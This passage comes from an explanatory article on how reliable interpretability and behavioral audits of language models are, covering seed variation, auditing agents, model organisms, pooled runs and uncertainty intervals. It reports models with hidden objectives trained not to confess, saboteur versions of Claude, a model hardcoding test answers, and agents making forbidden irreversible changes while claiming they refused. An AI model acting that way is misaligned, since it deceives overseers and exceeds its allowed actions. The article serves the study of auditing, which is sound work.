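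Chen and colleagues caution that the base is not really exchangeable with the reruns, because every run starts from it. Suppose each run replaces 100 edges at random, with no overlap between runs. Each trained model differs from the base in 100 edges, but two trained models differ from each other in 200. If training also makes the same 100 further replacements in every run, the distance from the base rises to 200 edges, while the distance between runs stays at 200. The trained models would fall within the band, even though training had changed the same 100 edges every time.

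The GRPO result is therefore not evidence that GRPO left the graph unchanged. For SFT, Chen and colleagues rely less on the p-value than on the size of the effect, its replication on Llama and the comparison with DPO.

### What an auditor can claim from one checkpoint

Most auditors have only one checkpoint from each stage of training. Chen and colleagues examined such a case, the public Tulu 3 models, which went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The SFT stage moved the graph by 0.33 and the DPO stage by 0.20. Only the reinforcement learning stage was run twice, with a different algorithm each time, and the two runs were 0.10 apart. With two runs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/3, and these two don't measure how much SFT or DPO varies.

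An auditor in this position can still report how a checkpoint differs from its base, but should measure both. In the GRPO model, the top 1% of active features at the later layer received 42.9% of the total edge weight. The figure for the base model was already 42.7%, so an auditor who measured only the GRPO model might have wrongly attributed this concentration to reinforcement learning.

A changed graph also doesn't show that the model computes its answers differently. Chen and colleagues disrupted the features whose edges appeared only in the SFT graph, and this affected the SFT model's output 12 times as much, on average, as disrupting random features did. However, the effect of disrupting these features, relative to that of disrupting features specific to the base graph, was slightly smaller in the SFT model than in the base model. The researchers therefore claim only that SFT changed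 the graph's structure.

The auditor of the budgeting assistant can test whether removing the hesitation direction stops the insurance recommendations without rerunning the training. If the general-purpose model shows no sign of the objective under the same tests, the auditor can add that the objective probably arose during the training on sales transcripts. The auditor would need more runs to say that such training tends to produce the objective. The company may already have some, if it trained several versions of the assistant and kept the unreleased ones.

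## When changed evidence changes the audit's verdict

If the auditor repeats the whole audit of the budgeting assistant, the top 20 features, their labels and their scores may all change. The company deciding whether to release the assistant mostly cares whether the conclusion changes too.

Verdict stability is the chance that a repeated audit reaches the same conclusion. If each run independently reports a hidden objective with probability *p*, two runs agree when both report one or neither does:

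*V* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

*V* is 1 when *p* is 0 or 1 and falls to its minimum of 0.5 when *p* is 0.5. If nine runs in ten report a hidden objective, *V* is 0.82.

A stable verdict can still be wrong. If the assistant has a hidden objective and the audit finds it in only 5% of runs, two runs agree about 90% of the time, almost always because both missed it. Raw agreement can also be high by chance when nearly all verdicts are the same. *The Stability Trap* (2026) studies language models that audit whether instructions were followed. On one question, 25 repeated runs agreed 99.8% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.58.

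### When the verdict is more stable than the evidence

Suppose five features of the budgeting assistant point to the insurance objective. Each makes the top 20 in half of all runs, independently of the others, and an auditor who sees any one of them will ask about insurance and uncover the behavior. A given feature appears in both of two runs with probability 1/4 and in at least one with probability 3/4, so only about a third of the relevant features found in either run are found in both. But each run has a 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, chance of finding at least one, and two runs reach the same verdict 94% of the time.

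Something similar may happen when an auditor changes SAEs. Many individual features do not reappear when an SAE is trained with a different seed, but Barez and colleagues note that broader groups of features with related meanings may be more consistent. A verdict that depends on finding any feature about selling would then be more stable than one that depends on finding a particular feature.

Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion about fine-tuned models when they replaced every feature of the trained SAE with a random direction. The effect of supervised fine-tuning was 16.4 standard deviations from the rerun average, compared with 15.9 for the trained SAE, and reinforcement learning still had no detectable effect. They tried only one set of random directions. The finding is also not evidence about the trained SAE's features, since random directions revealed the difference equally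 well.

Coarse verdicts are also more stable than detailed ones. Two auditors may agree that the assistant has a hidden objective but disagree about whether it is to sell insurance or to keep customers talking. Their yes-or-no verdicts match, but an engineer trying to remove the objective would need to know which auditor is right.

### When the verdict is less stable than the evidence

A verdict can also change when the evidence barely changes. Suppose 19 of the top 20 features are the same in every run, and the hesitation feature takes the last place in half of them. Any two runs' lists then have a Jaccard index of at least 19/21, or about 0.90. If the auditor reports a hidden objective only after seeing the hesitation feature, two runs reach the same verdict just half the time.

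Thresholds have a similar effect. An auditor might report a problem if the assistant pushes insurance in more than 10% of 200 test conversations. If the true rate is 10%, the measured rate has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so most runs give between 8% and 12%. The measurement is fairly precise, but the auditor would report a problem in close to half of the runs.

An audit can report that it found no problems only if every check comes back clean. Suppose an auditor runs 20 independent checks on a harmless model, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm. Any one check gives the same result in two runs 96% of the time. But all 20 checks are clean in 67% of runs, so two audits agree on whether they found anything 56% of the time. Following up each alarm with further tests would improve this agreement if those tests can tell a false alarm from a real problem.

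### An audit of insider-threat detectors

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) traces how choices in an interpretability audit affect the audit's conclusions, though it examines software that monitors employees rather than models with hidden objectives. An insider threat is a worker who misuses legitimate access, for example by copying confidential files before leaving the job. The study's detectors are built from language models. Each detector learns from written records of ordinary workdays and scores a new day by how poorly it predicts that day's record. The main data came from CERT, a simulated set of workplace logs with scripted misuse.

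To explain the scores, Angdembay used an SAE to find the five features that were most active on misuse days relative to a comparison group of other workers. In an exploratory analysis of five insiders, changing the comparison group or weighting workers equally replaced much of the selection. The original five features were active on only 14 of 73 misuse days set aside for testing, and those 14 days came from two workers, so the features partly reflected particular people.

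Angdembay then tested a fixed set of five features on 35 other insiders in a larger dataset. Removing the features made the detector worse at predicting misuse days, so it relied on them. But compared with a control edit, removing them had a smaller effect on misuse days than on matched normal days. An auditor could report that the detector uses these features, but not that they are specific to misuse.

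The result of this kind of test depends on the control. Angdembay also used a stricter control that leaves the five features intact but otherwise resembles the removal as closely as possible. Measuring resemblance requires a metric that weights the change in each neuron. One standard metric weights all neurons equally, and another weights each relative to its typical size. The two metrics lead to different controls and therefore different estimates of the effect.

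The tipping radius measures how sensitive the result is to this choice. Let *θ* be the effect of the removal minus the effect of the control, and let *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on be the rates at which *θ* changes as each neuron's weight changes on a logarithmic scale. The smallest change to the metric that should reduce *θ* to zero is

*R* = 2|*θ*| / (|*c*₁| + |*c*₂| + … + |*c*ₙ|)

Suppose *θ* is 4 and each of 400 neurons has a rate of 0.2 or −0.2. Then *R* is 8/80 = 0.1, so the auditor can erase the effect by changing the relative weight of any two neurons by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. This requires raising or lowering every weight in the direction that reduces *θ*. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and *θ* typically moves by only 1/√400, or 5%, of its value.

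Angdembay calculated the radius in 34 runs of seven language models, some of them detectors and others general-purpose models reading workplace records, security logs or web text. In 33 of the runs, the radius was at most 18% of the distance between the two standard metrics. Moving the metric that far in the worst direction and rerunning the model removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it. The exception was a small detector with a weak effect, where the radius was 74% or 93% of the distance, depending on the starting metric.

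Random changes of the same size moved the effect by at most 11%, except in five detector runs with small or uncertain effects, where they moved it by up to 27.5%. In most runs, switching completely from one standard metric to the other changed the effect's size by 1% to 46% but never its sign. An auditor who picked either standard metric in advance would therefore usually have reached the same conclusion about the effect's direction. The danger is in trying many metrics after seeing the results, which an ordinary robustness check with random changes would probably not expose.

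The radius is an approximation and not a guarantee, and whether it counts as small depends on the scale. When the distance between metrics was measured another way, the change that erased the effect was between 6.5% and 141% of the gap between the two standard metrics.

Analysts choose the metric and the comparison group, but the training seed is random. To test its effect, Angdembay retrained one detector with three new seeds. Under criteria set in advance, the finding that the effects were fragile replicated with one seed. The other two seeds were inconclusive because only three to nine cases had effects large enough to test, and the criteria required ten. The finding also replicated in both of two detectors trained with different seeds on logs from a competition with real participants.

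### Repeated runs of auditing agents

Nearly all the data on repeated audits come from auditing agents, because human auditors differ in skill and, as Anthropic points out, cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer.

AuditBench's 56 models combine 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country's interests, with four ways of training them into a model. An auditing agent that could only chat with the models found the hidden behavior in 35.5% of runs. The table shows the results for one model, which expresses skepticism about AI regulation when users discuss specific laws. The agent ran 16 times with each tool, which gives 120 pairs of runs per tool. The last column shows the share of those pairs in which both runs succeeded or both failed.

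| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the behavior | Pairs with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 16 | 88% |
| SAE features | 8 of 16 | 47% |
| Activation oracle | 14 of 16 | 77% |
| Batches of prompts written by another model | 15 of 16 | 88% |

The agent with no extra tool was as consistent as the best agent, but it was consistently wrong. Giving it SAE features made it right more often but much less consistent.

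The variation among the 16 runs with SAE features probably came from the agent, because the evidence hardly changed. The tool always ran the same 50 prompts through the same published SAE with the same labels. In successful runs, features about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to keep asking about AI policy until the bias appeared.

Sheshadri and colleagues chose this model as a case where tools made a difference, but SAEs helped little across all the models. The column of matching outcomes also overstates how similar the reports would look, since two failed runs count as a match even if they list different sets of ten wrong guesses. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behavior, so these results do not measure how often the agent would falsely flag a model without one.

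Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases in which a tool surfaces good evidence but the agent does no better. They give three explanations:

- Agents often leave a tool unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it.
- Some tools distract the agent. When it could read summaries from Petri, an automated program that tests models in conversation, it questioned the target itself about a third as often. It found a behavior related to animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without the summaries.
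- Agents may see the right evidence and fail to form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

Because of this gap, instability in the evidence may affect the verdict less than expected. If the agent ignores the SAE, a different SAE seed won't change its conclusion. But more stable evidence won't make the verdict stable if the agent interprets the same features differently from run to run.

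Changed evidence can also change individual answers without affecting average accuracy. In *Would this change your answer?*, an agent read a transcript and predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behavior. Outputs from SAEs, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders changed some of its predictions, but the improvements and new errors offset each other, and none of the tools raised its accuracy. The outputs usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior but almost never stated that one caused the other. For natural language autoencoders, a judge model found an explicit causal statement in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behavior.

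No published study appears to have repeated a whole interpretability audit while varying every random step. AuditBench reran the agent with the same SAE, labels and prompts. Chen and colleagues retrained the audited model but kept the SAEs. The studies that changed SAE seeds or redrew the passages used for labeling measured large changes but did not have an auditor reach a verdict, so it is unknown how often those changes would have altered an audit's conclusion.

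### How the audited model was trained

In AuditBench, the agent's success also depended on how the model organism was trained. Some models learned their behavior from documents describing it and others from example conversations. Researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, and in 22.2% of runs on models that learned from conversations and received the stronger training.

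Part of such a gap could arise because some models show the behavior more often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using up to seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tested whether four interpretability methods could reveal the quirk.

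The results still differed widely, and the training methods that made one quirk easiest to detect often did not do the same for another. With activation oracles, an investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another trained model's answers. Generating the training data differently also changed the results, even with the same quirk and training method.

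The evidence so far suggests that the random order of the training data matters far less than the designer's choice of training method. Szablewski and colleagues retrained the models for one quirk, a set of false facts about baking cakes, with two new data orderings, and most results barely changed. But the interpretability methods were generally poor at detecting this quirk, which left little room for the scores to vary, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the test on the other quirks.

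Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined one possible reason for these differences in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, that training can damage a model in other ways. They gave each copy of Llama 3.1 8B one of three biases in medical reasoning, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. An agent then ran three audits on each of the 163 copies in which the bias had taken hold, and a judge model scored the agent's descriptions of the bias from 1 to 5.

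Whether interpretability tools helped depended on the bias. All three tools improved the agent's scores for the race bias, but steering the model toward honesty lowered the scores for the age bias by 0.21. Without these tools, the agent did better on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

Damage from training was correlated with how much the tools revealed, but the direction differed between the race and gender biases. Models with the race bias that had kept more of their medical accuracy gave a larger number of relevant readings from the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations into likely words. Models with the gender bias that had kept more of their general chat ability gave fewer. Wang and colleagues caution that these correlations do not show that the damage itself affects what the tools reveal. Three audits per model are enough to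 compare averages but too few to show much about how stable the verdict on any one model is.

An agent that finds hidden objectives in 40% of runs on models trained on documents could have a much higher or lower success rate on the budgeting assistant, whose objective arose from sales transcripts.

### Repeated behavioral audits

Audits that look only at behavior also give different verdicts from run to run. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the model refused in some runs and complied in others. A single response still matched the verdict based on many samples 92.4% of the time across all temperatures, and 94.2% to 97.7% of the time at a fixed temperature.

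Rare damage is easier to miss. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models as agents on 20 office tasks, resetting the database before each run and checking afterwards for serious unauthorized changes. One task required board approval before an irreversible change, and at least one model from each of the six families made the change without it in some runs. In the main test, no model caused damage on every run of any task.

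When a model sometimes causes damage on a task, the chance that a single run looks clean is 1 minus the damage rate. That chance averaged 80% across 13 such model-task pairs in the development data and 57.5% across five in the main test, though Khurdi considers five pairs too few for a firm conclusion. The most capable model caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs, so an audit that ran that task once would miss the problem 84% of the time.

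Khurdi also found a case where the verdict depended on the type of evidence. One family of models made the forbidden change while saying it had refused. An auditor who read only the transcripts would have recorded a safe refusal, no matter how many times they repeated the test.

The models that conduct and score an audit also add variation to its results. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), an auditor model questioned a target model in Norwegian about safety and legal matters, and a judge model scored the conversation. The study varied all three models and calculated partial η², the share of variance a factor explains after setting aside the variance due to the other factors. The target accounted for 0.52, the auditor for 0.28 and the judge for 0.25 (these shares need not add up to 1). Much of the judges' disagreement was about the general level of the scores,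 which matters less when comparing two targets. Changing the auditor affected these comparisons more than changing the judge did.

They report that ten runs are enough for a stable score. For models with their safety training intact, a single run's score was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average on a 100-point scale, while the average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. The 0.9-point figure understates the error because the nine runs were among the ten. If a single run is typically off by about 8.7 points from the true average, the average of nine new runs would be off by about a third of that, or 2.9 points. That is still accurate enough to detect large differences between models, but not differences of two or three points.

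### Pooling several runs

An auditor can run the same audit several times and combine the results. If one run detects a problem with probability *p*, at least one of *n* independent runs detects it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a single run of the budgeting audit has a 40% chance of detecting the hidden objective. The chance that at least one of five independent runs detects it is then 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. But if each run has a 5% chance of a false alarm on a clean model, the chance of at least one false alarm in five runs is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

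An audit that requires more than one run to report the problem raises fewer false alarms but misses more real problems. The last two columns of the table give the chance that two complete audits agree when both follow the same rule.

| Rule for reporting a problem | Detection | False alarm | Agreement, hidden objective | Agreement, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run only | 40% | 5% | 52% | 91% |
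| At least 1 of 5 runs | 92% | 23% | 86% | 65% |
| At least 2 of 5 runs | 66% | 2% | 55% | 96% |
| At least 3 of 5 runs | 32% | 0.1% | 57% | 99.8% |

Pooling with the most sensitive rule thus makes the verdict more stable for a model with a problem and less stable for a clean one. The best rule depends on whether a person investigates every alarm before the audit reports anything. If so, a 23% false-alarm rate may be acceptable. If the alarm itself is the verdict, it probably isn't. If one model in ten had a hidden objective, 31% of the models flagged under the rule of at least one in five would have one, compared with 77% under the rule of at least two.

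Five runs with no detection are weak evidence that the audit would rarely find anything. As with continuations that never show a behavior, the detection rate could still be high, here up to 45% at 95% confidence (0.55⁵ is about 5%).

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of success on the model in question. Using an average over many models can be misleading. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on a single attempt. If it had that chance of success on every problem, it would have solved 88% within five attempts, but it solved 52.9%. Repeated attempts help little with problems that the agent almost always or almost never solves.

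Detection rates in AuditBench vary across behaviors in the same way. With chat alone, the agent found the animal welfare behavior in 60 of 64 runs but undue deference to users in only 17. An auditor told that a tool works 40% of the time needs to know whether it works in 40% of runs on every model, or in every run on 40% of models. In the second case, five runs on a model that the tool cannot handle will all fail.

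Runs that share a step can share a mistake. If all five runs use the same SAE and it has no hesitation feature, none of them can find that feature, even if the auditor interprets the other features five times. The 45% limit then applies only to audits that use that SAE.

Pooling has improved results on at least one hard case. Anthropic's investigator agent solved the auditing game built by Marks and colleagues in 13% of single runs. When researchers ran many agents in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Just four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time, but the combined agent also had to recognize a correct finding among incorrect ones, which takes more than a simple vote. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may overstate how well it would do on other models.

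The same evidence can lead to different verdicts depending on how an auditor combines it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* with five versions of Claude, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. For each version, an automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, along with average scores and a summary report. The averages and summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human auditor who used the same material, but read the transcripts with the most worrying scores, correctly identified all five versions within two hours.

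The automated auditor had usually flagged the missing evidence in the transcripts, but it disappeared in the averages because all five versions, including the two harmless ones, behaved somewhat erratically. Treutlein and colleagues note that every saboteur would have stood out in the averages if the harmless versions had been as well behaved as the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. As with the insider-threat features, the conclusion depended partly on the comparison group.

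## What an uncertainty interval can and cannot cover

An uncertainty interval covers only the steps the auditor varied. Suppose the auditor of the budgeting assistant uses one SAE to check 400 random conversations for signs of sales pressure, and calculates an interval from the differences between conversations. The interval shows how far the result might move with another 400 conversations, but not with an SAE trained from another seed, because the auditor held the SAE fixed.

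### Seeds and documents

Now suppose the auditor trains *S* SAEs with different seeds, runs each on the same *n* conversations, and averages the share of conversations flagged. The variance of that average is

variance = *σ*²(seed)/*S* + *σ*²(document)/*n*

where *σ*(seed) is the standard deviation between SAEs and *σ*(document) is the standard deviation between conversations. (The formula leaves out a term for conversations that affect some SAEs more than others, which shrinks as either *S* or *n* grows.)

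If *σ*(seed) is 6 percentage points and *σ*(document) is 40, four SAEs and 400 conversations give a variance of 36/4 + 1,600/400 = 13, or a standard error of 3.6 points. With unlimited conversations, the second term disappears but the first is still 9, so the standard error only falls to 3.0. More conversations cannot remove the seed noise, because the auditor analyzes all of them with the same four SAEs. Using 16 SAEs and the original 400 conversations would reduce the standard error to 2.5.

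The opposite mistake is to vary only the seed. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that process images and video, ran one model with three seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points. It warns against reading these as confidence intervals, because every run used the same test items and the choice of items is the main source of uncertainty. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) accounts for variation in both seeds and items by rerunning models with several seeds and bootstrapping the test items within each run.

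Using only a few seeds also gives a poor estimate of the seed noise. According to *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), with three runs the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.52 to 6.3 times the measured one. The same calculation gives 0.60 to 2.9 times for five runs and 0.76 to 1.5 times for 20. Having few runs also limits how low a p-value can go, just as it does when the audited model's training is rerun only a few times.

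### A worked example

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* reports intervals for both sources. The researchers trained five SAEs with 64 features each on TinyStories-1M, a small language model trained on children's stories. They measured the distance between each pair of SAEs from how often their features were active together, using 768 texts about animals and 768 about family. The average distance was 1.028 on the animal texts and 1.054 on the family texts, a difference of 0.026. The table gives 95% intervals for this difference.

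| What varied | SAEs | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 5 | 0.0228 to 0.0300 |
| Seeds | 5 | 0.0159 to 0.0369 |
| Documents and seeds | 20 | 0.0217 to 0.0305 |

The interval for seeds comes from a jackknife, which leaves out one SAE at a time and recalculates the result from the rest. The published distances give 0.0296, 0.0266, 0.0261, 0.0236 and 0.0261 when each of the five SAEs is left out in turn. The standard error is then

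√((*S* − 1)/*S* × sum of squared deviations from their average) = √(4/5 × 0.0000183) = 0.0038

This is about twice the standard error from documents, 0.0018. The interval is about three times as wide, rather than twice, because the researchers multiplied the standard error by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 to allow for the uncertainty of estimating it from five seeds.

Neither of the five-SAE intervals covers both sources of noise, seeds and documents. With 20 SAEs, the standard error from seeds fell to 0.0013. Documents then became the larger source, so adding documents would reduce the noise more than adding seeds.

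All three intervals exclude zero, but they do not cover variation from data order, because every SAE saw the same training text in the same order. The result also did not carry over to GPT-2, Pythia-160M or a larger TinyStories model, where intervals based on ten seeds all included zero.

### Coverage and rare events

If an auditor repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, 95% of those intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the interval's coverage. Researchers can measure coverage by creating an artificial population with a known true value, drawing many samples from it, and counting how many of the resulting intervals contain that value.

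In such a test, the bootstrap intervals from *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* had coverage of 94.5% to 95.5%. The researchers then added a rare type of document that made up 0.5% of the population and strongly affected the result. They drew 200 samples of each size.

| Documents per sample | Chance of missing the rare type | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 73% | 27.5% |
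| 256 | 28% | 72.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 92.5% |
| 4,096 | almost 0 | 93.5% |

With 64 documents, 145 of the 200 samples contained no rare documents, and the intervals failed for all 145. A bootstrap redraws documents from the original sample, so it can never include a type that the sample lacks.

A bootstrap interval can have zero width. If a behavior occurs on 2% of questions, 36% of random samples of 50 questions miss it. The interval from each of those samples runs from 0% to 0% and excludes the true rate, so the method's coverage here cannot exceed 64%.

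Safety audits are especially prone to this problem because they often look for behavior that is rare in ordinary use. For a yes-or-no outcome, an exact binomial limit avoids the problem, as with the upper limits given earlier for continuations that never show a behavior. The problem is harder to avoid for an average, because a document missing from the sample could have an effect of any size unless the score has a fixed maximum.

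### Results that are not numbers

A circuit, feature, label or verdict has no standard error, but an auditor can repeat the step that produced it and report how often the same result recurs. The table gives examples of these rates with 95% Wilson intervals, which suit small counts.

| Result | What the auditor repeats | What they report | Example | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit edge | Circuit discovery on new prompts | Inclusion frequency | 17 of 20 | 64% to 95% |
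| Feature | SAE training with new seeds | Reappearance rate | 6 of 8 | 41% to 93% |
| Label | Labeling with new draws | Agreement with the reported label | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| Verdict | The audit | Detection rate | 8 of 16 | 28% to 72% |

The first three examples are invented. The last is the AuditBench agent's record when it used SAE features to audit the model that was skeptical of AI regulation. The interval for that record covers only the agent's own variation.

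These intervals are valid only if the repeats are independent. If an auditor calculates an edge's inclusion frequency from bootstrap datasets, using 10,000 datasets instead of 100 makes the estimate more precise but adds no information about new prompts.

The auditor also needs to define what counts as the same result. In the TinyStories experiment, only 1.1% of features had a match in another SAE when the researchers compared directions, with the usual threshold of 0.7. When they compared activations instead, 31% had a match on the animal texts and 29% on the family texts. The difference between topics had an interval of 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points, far smaller than the gap between the two definitions.

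A rule for breaking ties can matter as much. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared the top ten attention heads in an ordinary model and one with most of its weights set to zero. The lists overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between heads, but much less when ties were broken at random. They computed their bootstrap intervals by resampling the comparisons under the fixed rule, so the intervals did not include the variation from tie-breaking.

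### False discoveries among many features

An auditor who tests hundreds of features will find some that pass by chance, as happened in the dead salmon experiment. One remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features selected.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. Applied to the budgeting assistant, the method would work as follows:

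1. The auditor collects conversations and marks the ones in which the assistant pushed insurance.
2. A program creates a knockoff of each feature. The knockoffs are correlated with one another and with the other features just as the originals are, but they contain no further information about the marks.
3. The program trains a logistic regression to predict the marks from the features and knockoffs together. Each feature's score *W* is the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
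4. The auditor selects the features with *W* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the smallest threshold for which

(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

and *q* is the target false discovery rate. A feature with no information of its own is equally likely to beat its knockoff or lose to it. The number of features that lose by at least *t* therefore estimates how many of the selected ones are false.

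Enkhbayar applied the method to 4,096 film-review sentences to find features in Pythia-70M related to whether a review was positive. With *q* = 0.1, the method selected 129 of 512 features. At most 11 features can have lost by the threshold or more, since (11 + 1)/129 is just under 0.1.

The guarantee depends on knowing how the features are jointly distributed. Enkhbayar assumes a Gaussian distribution, which describes SAE features poorly because they are usually zero and never negative. The guarantee is also an average over repeated use, so it does not mean that at most 10% of these particular 129 features are false, although the paper suggests in places that it does.

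The knockoffs are random, and Enkhbayar used one seed, so another seed could select different features. Enkhbayar also tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 features. A similar filter could remove the hesitation feature before the test. Selected features are associated with the behavior but do not necessarily cause it. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise does not follow, because a real feature can miss the threshold.

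### Stopping early and picking the best result

An ordinary interval assumes that the auditor fixed the sample size in advance. But auditors often check the results as they come in and stop when the answer looks clear. If they test for an effect at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes confidence sequences for experiments that change a model's activations. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every test, and the chance that all the intervals contain the true value is at least 95%, so the auditor can stop testing at any point.

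For scores between 0 and 1, an interval for a fixed number of tests *n* is the average plus or minus

√(log(2/*δ*) / (2*n*))

where *δ* is the allowed chance of error, such as 0.05. To turn this into a confidence sequence, Asiaee replaces *δ* with 6*δ*/(π²*n*²) at test *n*. These smaller allowances add up to *δ* over all possible values of *n*. After 1,000 tests, the margin is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for the fixed interval.

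A second version uses betting to get narrower intervals. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the true average is *m*. After *n* scores *Y*, the gambler has

*K*ₙ(*m*) = (1 + *λ*₁(*Y*₁ − *m*)) × … × (1 + *λ*ₙ(*Y*ₙ − *m*))

where each bet *λ* depends only on earlier scores. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The interval contains every value of *m* for which the gambler has less than $20.

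Betting works well when scores vary little. Asiaee restored circuits' activations from the clean prompt and measured how much of GPT-2 small's behavior on the IOI task returned. After 2,000 tests, the margin was about 0.005 with betting and 0.070 with the simpler method. In a separate simulation that checked the results after every ten tests, the 95% betting intervals had 96.6% coverage.

Auditors may also want to concentrate on tests that are likely to reveal failures. Asiaee allows this if each result is weighted by how often the intended plan would have chosen that test, divided by how often the auditor chose it. A test chosen five times as often as planned counts one fifth as much. In the experiments, choosing tests based on past failures took a median of 118 tests to show that one simplified network was unfaithful, compared with 88 for ordinary random sampling, and it was much slower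 at showing that a good one was faithful.

Choosing the best of several candidates requires a separate correction. If an auditor calculates independent 95% intervals for 20 circuits, the chance that at least one misses its true value is 64%. The Bonferroni correction gives each of *K* candidates an error allowance of *δ*/*K*, here 0.25%, so that all 20 intervals contain their true values at least 95% of the time. For the same number of tests, the formula above gives margins about 35% wider. The correction must count every circuit the auditor tried, including those left out of the report.

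These guarantees require scores that fall within a known range and inputs drawn independently from a stated population. The auditor must choose each test before seeing its score and state which interventions the claim covers, because the result can depend heavily on them. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, one simplified version matched the original in 98% of tests when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and in 56% when the chance was 50%. Both estimates can be precise because they measure agreement under different interventions.

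### Multiverse analysis

Auditors can examine their own choices with a multiverse analysis, which repeats the analysis under many defensible settings. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method in psychology.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied it to circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The study varied seven choices, including how to search for the circuit, how to score it and which seed to use for drawing prompts. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU AI Act, describing where in the model the computation happens and how widely it is spread.

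In 73.2% of pairs, the two combinations gave different statements. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that a large circuit in the early layers does the work. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that a small circuit in the late layers does it. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, 27.1% of pairs still differed on the layers.

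Using one scoring metric throughout reduced the disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%, while using one seed reduced it by only 0.09 percentage points. Seeds may still matter, because two combinations with the same seed still differ in other settings. A direct test would compare combinations that differ only in the seed.

As in the earlier example with 12 combinations of settings, the 41.1% is not the probability that the statement is true. That figure depends partly on Mahale's rule for cutting off circuits, which discarded most results from three of the four metrics, so the fourth supplied 52% of the circuits instead of the planned 25%. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers treat the most frequent result as the most likely.

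For numerical results, the simplest summary is the range:

range = largest estimate − smallest estimate

The range of results across settings is not a confidence interval either. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (Saraceno and Calcagnì, 2026) treats the settings as a fixed list, not a random sample, so the range has no coverage rate. Adding a setting can widen the range but never narrow it. The range also mixes real differences between settings with sampling noise. If 100 settings had the same true result and independent noise, their estimates would typically span about five standard errors. To separate these, the paper describes the uncertainty within each setting separately from the differences between settings.

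Researchers disagree about how much a multiverse analysis can prove. *IPMAN* (2026) traces the dispute to whether an estimate means anything apart from the settings that produced it. Some methods test all the settings jointly. *Boba* (2020), a program for multiverse analysis, does this by shuffling the data to remove any real effect, rerunning every setting, and comparing the original estimates with the shuffled ones. This test can show that an effect exists, but not which setting is right.

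The choice of settings can also decide the outcome. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran multiverse analyses on the same data about teenagers' use of digital technology. One found only a small link with well-being, and the other found a substantial negative link for girls' use of social media. Different settings may also correspond to different questions, in which case we have no reason to expect their results to agree. This may explain some of the disagreement in Mahale's study, since its metrics measure different things.

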